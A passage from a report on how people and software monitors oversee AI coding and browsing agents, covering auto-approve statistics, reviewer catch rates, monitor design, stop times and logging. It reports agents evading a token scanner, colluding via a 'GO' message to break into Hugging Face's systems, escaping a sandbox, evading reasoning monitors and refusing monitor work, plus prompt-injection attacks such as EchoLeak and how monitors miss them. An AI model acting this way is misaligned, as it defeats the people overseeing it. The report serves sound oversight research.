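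People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic defines a turn as the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

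The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests the drop reflects an influx of new users and a return from holiday projects to more limited work tasks.

The agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. The most common reason Anthropic lists for these pauses was to offer a choice between approaches, at 35%. Only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

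On the public API, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. Human involvement fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on harder ones. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample.

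Anthropic reported that by August, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. The company then made auto mode the default on most plans, so if it repeated the February study now, it would observe people who started from a different default.

### Better supervision or complacency

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Developers' own accounts give this some support. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing coding agents as early as configuration and planning. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) set constraints in advance, followed the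 work as it ran and reviewed the results afterwards. Someone who has already restricted what an agent can reach may skip its approval prompts without giving up much control.

Research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, suggests that people who approve an agent's actions may miss its mistakes. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" of 1983. Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. Later researchers found that people monitor reliable automation less closely, a tendency known as complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. Approval prompts invite this bias, because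 an agent that asks to run a command is in effect recommending it.

Attention also fades with time, even when people have no recommendation to rely on. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed noticeably more of these double jumps after the first half-hour. Approval fatigue depends more on the number of requests than on the hours worked. Shorter shifts might help with fading attention, and fewer prompts might reduce approval fatigue, but neither gives people a reason to doubt an agent that has been right all day.

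One regular user told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. But *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which surveyed developers twice, found that while some had become less cautious by the second survey, others were spending more time on checking.

Anthropic's interruption figures fit either interpretation. Users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing a command, but users on auto-approve have to interrupt it, so part of the rise may be objections they would once have made by refusing. Auto-approve may also make turns longer, giving users more time to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks. They are also unusually heavy users. The auto-approve data cover only people who signed up after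 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day.

The reasons for interrupting Claude also don't establish whether people catch its mistakes. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive. Anthropic doesn't list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons.

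Both interpretations could be true of the same person. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for future testing, that developers review an agent's approval requests less closely if they watch its output and interrupt it. Such a developer might catch a misguided redesign in progress but still approve a bad command.

To tell whether experienced users are supervising better or growing complacent, researchers would need to compare how often they interrupt when the agent is doing something wrong with how often they interrupt when it isn't. Users who are supervising better should interrupt more of the bad turns than beginners do, and sooner, while complacent users should miss more of them, however often they interrupt overall. Anthropic could test this by planting harmless errors in the sessions of users who agree to it, assigning approval settings at random, and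 following the same people from their tenth session to their 750th. Recording whether the agent's window was visible on the screen at the time would also help.

In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues with 36 programmers, those with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing the defects in an agent's code. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the result gives little support to Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users have "more honed instincts" for when to intervene.

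### How many mistakes people catch in experiments

Anthropic ran the largest experiment and reported it in August, when it changed the default. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company check answers a web-browsing agent had already produced.

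| Experiment | What was wrong | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command in a coding session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 programmers | Code defects that the supplied tests didn't reveal | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees | Four of eight answers | 54% |
| Yan, 34 people approving every action | Seven of 18 actions went beyond the task | 60% |
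| Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers | Six of 12 requests broke the user's limits | 45% to 76%, depending on the prompt |

Participants in Anthropic's test knew they were being evaluated but not why. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 participants, 143 (14%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

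About 17% of testers caught the dangerous command early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. That looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the command at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. If the decline is real, it would matter in ordinary use, where Anthropic says users can face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day. In another analysis, Anthropic found that average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week.

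Anthropic's low figure may partly reflect how rare the dangerous command was. In the other experiments, a third or more of the items were faulty, which gave participants more reason to stay suspicious. Anthropic's test is probably closer to normal work in this respect, since most requests there are fine. But its testers had no projects of their own at stake, and people might be more careful with a command that could delete their own files. The studies also differ in their tasks and participants, so the comparison is only suggestive. Willison points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands, but he accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe.

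Yan's catch rate depends on what counts as a mistake. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel, in which it sometimes did things nobody had asked for. It called the airport to confirm a flight, for example, and 30 of the 34 people whose approval was required for every action allowed the call. Many travellers would welcome such a call, and if it isn't counted as a mistake, the group's catch rate rises from 60% to 68%. But about a third of the group also let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is harder to see as helpful.

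Dissanayake and colleagues tracked what people did when they missed an agent's mistakes. In one task, the agent's code for totalling a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, since the balance should then be zero. Across 71 attempts at tasks with hidden defects, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65, which an observer might well have called careful review. They produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 attempts, recognised the defect in 30 of those, and fixed it in 28. In 34 of the 43 attempts where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

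A supervised agent can still do better than a person working alone. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight online tasks by themselves and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator, without knowing that the study was about manipulative web designs. Hossain and colleagues report that overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

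### When agents produce more than people can review

Reviewers at work also have to get through everything their colleagues' agents produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The study tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew only by half, so the load on each reviewer also doubled.

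The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. But there were 310 pull requests after the change for every 100 before it, so the number with reviewer comments rose from about 39 to 65. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. People appear to have kept up their careful reviewing and let the extra work through with less scrutiny.

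Distrust or favouritism toward AI doesn't explain the change. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, and they received about 9% more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in review across 224 organisations. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on code written with AI, and to 46% on other code. In those organisations, AI-written changes were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a formal review.

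He et al. found no matching rise in reversed changes or follow-up fixes. Perhaps much of the earlier reviewing caught little, or the automated reviewers that the company added caught what people missed. There may also be damage that these measures leave out, such as incidents, undetected defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. He et al. rule out only a sudden drop in quality. It is safer for a deployer to plan reviewers' time along with the agents' output, and to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review.

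### Changes that help reviewers, and changes that don't

The best-supported improvement is to tell the reviewer what an action will do. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which looks harmless, but several steps earlier it had copied raw invoice rows into the file. Participants approved 55% of unsafe requests like this when they saw a conventional prompt. They approved 43% when the prompt added the exact details of the action, and 33% when it also included the user's original instruction and a full log. They approved the fewest, 24%, when the prompt used the facts in the log to state the consequence directly, for example that the attachment contained material built from raw invoice rows.

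Most of that improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from the final step, from the log to the stated consequence, may have been chance, since the estimated range runs from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. The clearest prompt took 33 seconds to answer instead of 16, and the extra time costs about 19 cents at the $40 an hour used earlier. Participants also rejected slightly more good requests. The better prompt would still be well worth the extra cost for the customer email in the previous section, where approval paid for itself at a catch rate of one in three.

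Reviewers also need to know the subject. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. A company whose staff approve an agent's work without understanding the subject shouldn't expect them to find many of its mistakes.

Testing reviewers and showing them their results may also help. Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, though practice could explain some of the improvement. Seeing a single failure probably isn't enough of a warning, because its effect seems to wear off quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the result needs repeating.

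Reducing the number of prompts is popular, but experimental support for it is limited. In one of Yan's groups, software handled eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants approved those seven actions 46% of the time, compared with 40% for participants who were asked about all 18. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't contradict the decline that Anthropic saw after 50. But it suggests that people don't necessarily make better decisions when they get fewer prompts.

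Yan also had a group write standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Overall, the group stopped only 40% of such actions. Yan recruited some of the group separately, so the comparison with the other groups isn't fully random. If a deployer offers standing rules, it should encourage users to choose "never" for anything they are sure they don't want.

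Showing people how an agent reached its result can make them worse at catching its mistakes. In an early study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people identified 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements, although the two groups of tasks weren't equally hard. People who were fooled often said the process looked reasonable. The researchers then built an interface that combined the list of requirements with the agent's assumptions and links to its evidence. In the final study, participants found errors somewhat faster with this interface, but the results work out to 13 of 24 wrong answers caught with either interface. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the other (3.6).

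Showing the plan first has a similar weakness. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) let people edit an agent's plan for everyday tasks, such as arranging trips, before it began. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, involving users in the planning didn't lead them to trust the agent appropriately. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, but a sensible plan can still make a badly executed step look acceptable. Checking during the task can save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), confirming intermediate steps cut completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of the 48 participants strongly preferred it. These figures don't measure how many errors the participants caught.

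None of these changes helps when the user has turned the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, an auto-approve setting let the agent act without asking. In 31, prompts that showed a command without its effect on the files contributed to the damage.

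## Monitoring a running agent and stopping it

Once a user turns the prompts off, a software monitor may be the only thing that can stop a bad action before it takes effect. Software doesn't tire the way people do. When Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into each tester's session, auto mode blocked about the same share in long sessions as in short ones. But monitors also raise false alarms, and a correct alarm is of little use if nobody can act on it in time.

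### From a tool call to an alarm

Anthropic describes auto mode in enough detail to show how it handles a single action. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent lists the branches on the company's shared server, picks out those that match a pattern and requests to run a command that would delete them. Anthropic adapted this case from its internal log of agents' mistakes.

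The harness first checks whether the request needs review. The agent can read and search files without review, and it can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can check those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the monitor, which is a second AI model. Before sending the deletion to the monitor, the harness removes everything from the conversation except the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

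The monitor is instructed to block when in doubt, and it first gives a one-word verdict. If that verdict is to block, the monitor receives the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. It compares the action with more than twenty block rules, looks for a listed exception, and considers whether the user authorised this particular action. It would block the deletion, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The harness sends the refusal and the reason to the agent, which can then look for a safer way to do the job. After repeated refusals, the harness prompts the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask.

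Anthropic's engineers withheld the agent's own explanations from the monitor because an agent can produce a persuasive excuse for a bad action, such as claiming that the user has already approved it. They also left out tool results because prompt injections arrive that way, and a separate check scans those results for hidden instructions. A version of the monitor that read everything caught less of the agents' overreach, while one that read only tool calls missed the least but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

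A trajectory monitor examines an agent's whole sequence of actions, and chain-of-thought monitoring may reveal what an agent is about to do before it does it. OpenAI also runs small classifiers on a model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it produces each piece of text. Network monitoring records which addresses and accounts a machine contacts, regardless of what the model writes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an alert about unusual use of credentials led the company to the agents.

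Each monitor turns what it reads into a score or a verdict, and its designers have to choose how much suspicion triggers an alarm. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested how well several models could find misbehaviour in agents' transcripts that people had already labelled. With the threshold set so that 5% of the innocent transcripts raised a false alarm, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a higher score) and about 80% of the sandbagging (hiding an ability). Catching more meant accepting more false alarms. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the job, so it's worth testing that a model will act as a monitor before relying on it.

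The threshold also depends on what an alarm triggers. If the harness blocks one action and the agent tries something else, a false alarm wastes a few seconds. If the harness asks the user, a false alarm interrupts them. Paging an engineer at night or halting a week-long run is much more disruptive, so either should require stronger evidence.

### Harm spread over many steps

Suppose a company lets its agent issue refunds of up to $100 without review. A dishonest customer misleads the agent, and it sends 30 refunds of $90 to the same account. A monitor that checks each action separately passes all 30, and the company loses $2,700. To catch this, the monitor has to consider earlier refunds when it checks the latest one.

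OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident from tests of an internal model built to work alone for long periods. While working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to retrieve them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token. The model then disguised the token so that the scanner would no longer recognise it. Each step could look acceptable alone, but the sequence clearly shows that the model was evading the scanner. The model also wrote this, both to the user and in its reasoning.

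OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on a machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating was partly due to luck.

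A trajectory monitor can also flag a problem late. If it takes ten refunds to establish a pattern, nine have already gone out. A deployer who can run only one kind of monitor should check single actions where one mistake does lasting damage, and whole trajectories where small amounts of damage add up.

### Auto mode and auto-review in tests

OpenAI's closest equivalent to auto mode is auto-review, a setting in Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent acts freely inside its sandbox, and when it needs to do something outside, a separate model reviews the request in the user's place. OpenAI gives the decision to a different model because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat the sandbox boundary as an obstacle.

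In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

Both companies tested their monitors mainly on harmful actions they had collected or invented.

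| Monitor and date | What it had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real cases of agents overreaching | 83% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 94% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 89% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Invented cases of agents overreaching | 90% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Prompt injections of three kinds | 99% |
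| Auto-review, April 2026 | Prompt injections of all kinds tested | 90% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Harmful trajectories from a hard benchmark | 96% |

The rows can't be used to rank the two products, because the tests differ. In the last row, for example, OpenAI counted a trajectory as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it. The fall from 99% to 90% on prompt injection came from adding attacks that delete or tamper with data. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly let those through because they weren't serious enough.

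The 52 real cases are the most informative test but also the smallest, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as consent to overwrite the code's history.

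In the August test, auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, about 11%. The testers refused only six of those, so a person reviewing the same prompts would have caught few of the commands the monitor missed, at least if they didn't know what to look for. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

A monitor's catch rate is only useful alongside its false-alarm rate, because a monitor that blocked every action would also catch every harmful one. In March, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 harmless calls has about a 55% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. Anthropic didn't publish a new false-alarm rate with the 89% catch rate in August, although it had changed the monitor since March.

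To measure usability, OpenAI tested auto-review on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. A few of the other 0.9% may have been correct rejections, since people sometimes approve commands they shouldn't.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI grader found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own settings, and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing different work.

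### Willison's remaining objections

The programmer Simon Willison worries more about prompt injection than about agents' accidents. Anthropic's answer is a test it commissioned from a company called Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. (OpenAI updated auto-review before Anthropic published the results.)

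The zero is weaker evidence for the monitor than it seems, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With auto mode off and no other safeguard, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average, and at that rate 720 attempts would be expected to produce fewer than one success. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and a real attacker could tune them against the current one.

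Auto mode did less well in tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked, and Anthropic gave the monitor more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the improved monitor caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate of the monitor's miss rate in ordinary use.

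Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he describes an attack he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. A project's instructions tell the agent to run an ordinary-looking package before the tests, and the package steals the data. Installing packages is routine in programming, so the command would look harmless even to a careful reader. He recommends running agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. That protects against attacks a monitor can't recognise, but it rules out jobs that need such access.

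### Ten harmful actions in a million

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. The monitor catches 89% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless ones. On an average day, it raises 8.9 real alerts and about 5,000 false ones. If b is the share of actions that are harmful, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

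bc / (bc + (1 − b)f),

which here is about one in 563. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

The usual remedy is a slower second check on whatever the first one flags. In Anthropic's March tests, the second stage of auto mode cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of real overreach missed from 6.6% to 17%. It removed about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correct ones. If a person needs two minutes for each alert, a second check with the same effect would change the company's day as follows.

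| Per day | First check only | With a second check |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| False alerts | 5,000 | 235 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 563 | 1 in 31 |
| Harmful actions missed | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Time to review the alerts | 167 hours | 8 hours |

The second check reduces the work from about 21 people to one, but it also lowers the overall catch rate from 89% to 79%, which means roughly one more missed action a day. That is worthwhile if people would otherwise skim or ignore most of the alerts, as they probably would with 5,000, unless the extra miss could be the deletion of a production database. The company could let the second check clear only alarms about reversible actions and send alarms about irreversible ones straight to a person.

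The company could also monitor only some of the agent's actions. Suppose nine of the ten harmful actions are among the 20,000 that touch live systems or send something outside the company. A monitor that covers only those 20,000 raises about eight real alerts and 100 false ones, without a second check. But it will always miss the tenth harmful action, and it will miss more if the company has guessed wrong about which actions are dangerous.

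False alerts matter much less if they never reach a person. When auto mode wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually needs one more attempt, so a false-alert rate that would overwhelm a team of reviewers can be tolerable for a monitor that blocks actions by itself.

### How long it takes to stop an agent

After the July incident, OpenAI set time limits for its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a chain of monitors that begins with the activation classifiers, which check all text a model produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing required for the model use it covers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the later layers as a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation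 and a human response.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing when in doubt is the right rule, but the agent could still run for about an hour after the monitors first detect the activity.

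An hour is quick enough for some incidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked over several days. OpenAI says its current monitors, which did not cover those tests, would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. This may overstate how the monitors would have done without hindsight, because OpenAI had by then studied the incident and improved them on the same kinds of behaviour. An hour would have been too slow at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds and only a block before the action could have prevented it.

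Paging has to work at weekends too. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents got into Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

An agent can keep running long after someone decides to stop it. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes the delay, and *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the kill switch failed. An assessment of oversight should give little weight to a stop mechanism that nobody has tested under realistic conditions.

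OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, in place in November 2026, that is connected to all the company's research uses of its models and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. An agent that makes one tool call every five seconds can make about seven more in that time, compared with 720 in an hour. The 35 seconds don't include detection and investigation, which still make up most of the delay. OpenAI says it aims to shut down severe cases automatically, which would remove the wait for a person but would also mean that every false alarm of that kind halts a run.

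Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself breaks down. Deployers of ordinary agents should likewise decide in advance whether an agent waits or carries on when its monitor crashes. Carrying on is convenient, but then a fault in the monitor, or an attack on it, leaves the agent unwatched.

Stopping a model's output doesn't necessarily stop what the agent has started. A program it launched may keep running, and a password it copied still works. Whoever stops the agent may also have to end those programs and cancel its credentials, which is much easier if the agent had its own account from the start.

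Someone who can watch an agent but can't stop it can do little more than record the damage. Summer Yue was in that position for three minutes because the off-switch was in another room. In a company, the person who sees the alert may lack the authority to stop the agent and have to find a manager willing to interrupt an expensive run. OpenAI responded to the July incident partly by clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The engineer on call should be able to stop a run without asking anyone, since pausing one by mistake usually does less harm than letting a harmful one continue.

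### What monitors miss

Some failures happen because the action never reaches the monitor. Auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project folder, although a file there may control how a live service runs. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of 128 tasks in running software systems, written so that it was unclear what the user had permitted. Auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions, partly because the agent made many of the changes by editing files. The deliberate ambiguity makes this test much harder than Anthropic's, but real instructions are often ambiguous too.

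Auto-review has a similar gap. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, any command that the sandbox permits runs without review. The agent can therefore delete the only copy of a folder in the sandbox without the reviewer receiving a request. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that auto-review doesn't defend against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because the model's requests could look harmless. They recommend monitoring the model's chain of thought as well.

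Reading an agent's reasoning also has limits. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue that something had gone wrong. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the newer model evades such monitors more often in some tests. A monitor that checks only actions can still catch a harmful command from such a model.

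Developers often build an agent's monitor from their own models, so the agent and monitor may share weaknesses. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July incident, it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help read about 1,300 transcripts. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that the model often "uncritically" adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of a model, that they would detect an agent running without authorisation, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted.

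Adding more agents may not add more checking, because each one can leave a problem for the others or accept another's claim that an action is allowed. OpenAI reports that during the July break-in, one agent noted in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on a message board the agents had improvised, and the first went ahead. Some of the other agents refused to take part.

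Teams of agents also make it harder for a monitor to tell what a person authorised. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from a user, so a task that no person asked for can look approved. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's own request is still there for comparison. It also checks the second agent's full list of actions when the work comes back, in case a prompt injection took effect during the task. If this second check finds something suspicious, auto mode adds a warning for the first agent but doesn't discard the work.

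## What to record so that an agent's conduct can be reconstructed

Finding out a month later why an agent emailed a stranger requires a stored record, which real-time monitoring need not keep. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction between monitoring and logging, comparing monitoring to a messaging-app filter that can delete harmful messages without keeping anyone's chats. The paper assesses three ways to learn who uses agents, where, how and why: identifiers that mark an action as an agent's, real-time monitoring, and activity logs.

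An agent's conduct should be easier to reconstruct than a person's. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers, unlike employers of human staff, can design an agent to record its activities automatically and in detail. But even a very long log may omit information that an investigator needs.

### The fields of a useful log

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The user's task and the system instructions, word for word | What did people tell the agent to do? |
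| Versions of the model and harness | Which system acted, and can someone run it again? |
| Accounts, tools and permissions, and who granted them | What could the agent reach? |
| Each tool call with its result | What did the agent do, and what information did it have? |
| Each approval, with the approver's identity and the prompt they saw | Who agreed, and to what? |
| Messages between agents | Where did an instruction come from? |
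| Alerts, with who opened them and when | Did anyone know in time? |
| Times from one clock | What happened first? |

The log should contain the text that the model received before each action, including any summary the harness made. By Summer Yue's account, her instruction to wait was still in her chat history but no longer in the model's input. Someone who read only a log of her messages could conclude that the agent had disregarded an instruction it still had.

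The log should identify the credential used for each call but not contain the credential itself, since anyone who can read the log could otherwise steal it. At PocketOS, such an entry would have shown that the agent deleted the database using a token from a file unrelated to its task.

Messages between agents can explain a change of course that otherwise looks spontaneous, as the "GO" message did in the Hugging Face break-in. But a harness can record only the channels it controls, and the agents in that case had improvised their own. Network records can help reconstruct communication the harness missed.

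### What investigators need

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start from the possible causes of an incident and ask what evidence would tell them apart. Some causes lie in the system, such as its training or standing instructions. Others lie in the context, such as a vague task or an email with hidden commands. The rest are what they call cognitive errors, meaning visible failures such as overlooking an input.

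To test these explanations, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the agent's tools. The tool information should include how the agent got access to each tool and the tool's state before and after the agent used it. If an agent bought the wrong thing, for example, investigators may need to know what was already in the shopping cart. In serious cases, they may also need access to the same model version to run the task again.

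Ezell and colleagues apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information showed that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. The answer would affect the repair, and logs of the model's inputs and reasoning might have provided it. The framework remains a proposal, since this one case study was done without internal records.

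Under one proposal, an incident report would give the agent's exact version, a description of its tools and a redacted log, and the developer would keep the full log for investigators who ask. Public incident databases usually have neither log, because they rely on news articles and voluntary submissions.

### Logging standards

Two formal standards for AI logs are being developed. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart had gone out for comment. An earlier draft from ISO/IEC (2025) suggests that a log entry include the time, source, event type, content and a severity rating. The draft covers all kinds of AI systems and leaves the choice of which events to log to a risk assessment.

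The European draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, builds on the international one and is meant to support the EU's AI Act. It treats traceability fairly narrowly, in that the logs should let an authority or provider verify that the system was the version on the market and was operating within its intended purpose.

Engineers also need common field names to combine logs from different products. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, is writing them in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, but Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that they were still in development on 21 August, with no official release. A company that adopts them now should record which version it used.

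An agent could satisfy the European draft's definition of traceability and still email a file to the wrong person, so a deployer will often want to record more than that definition implies.

### A confidential file and two people called Alex

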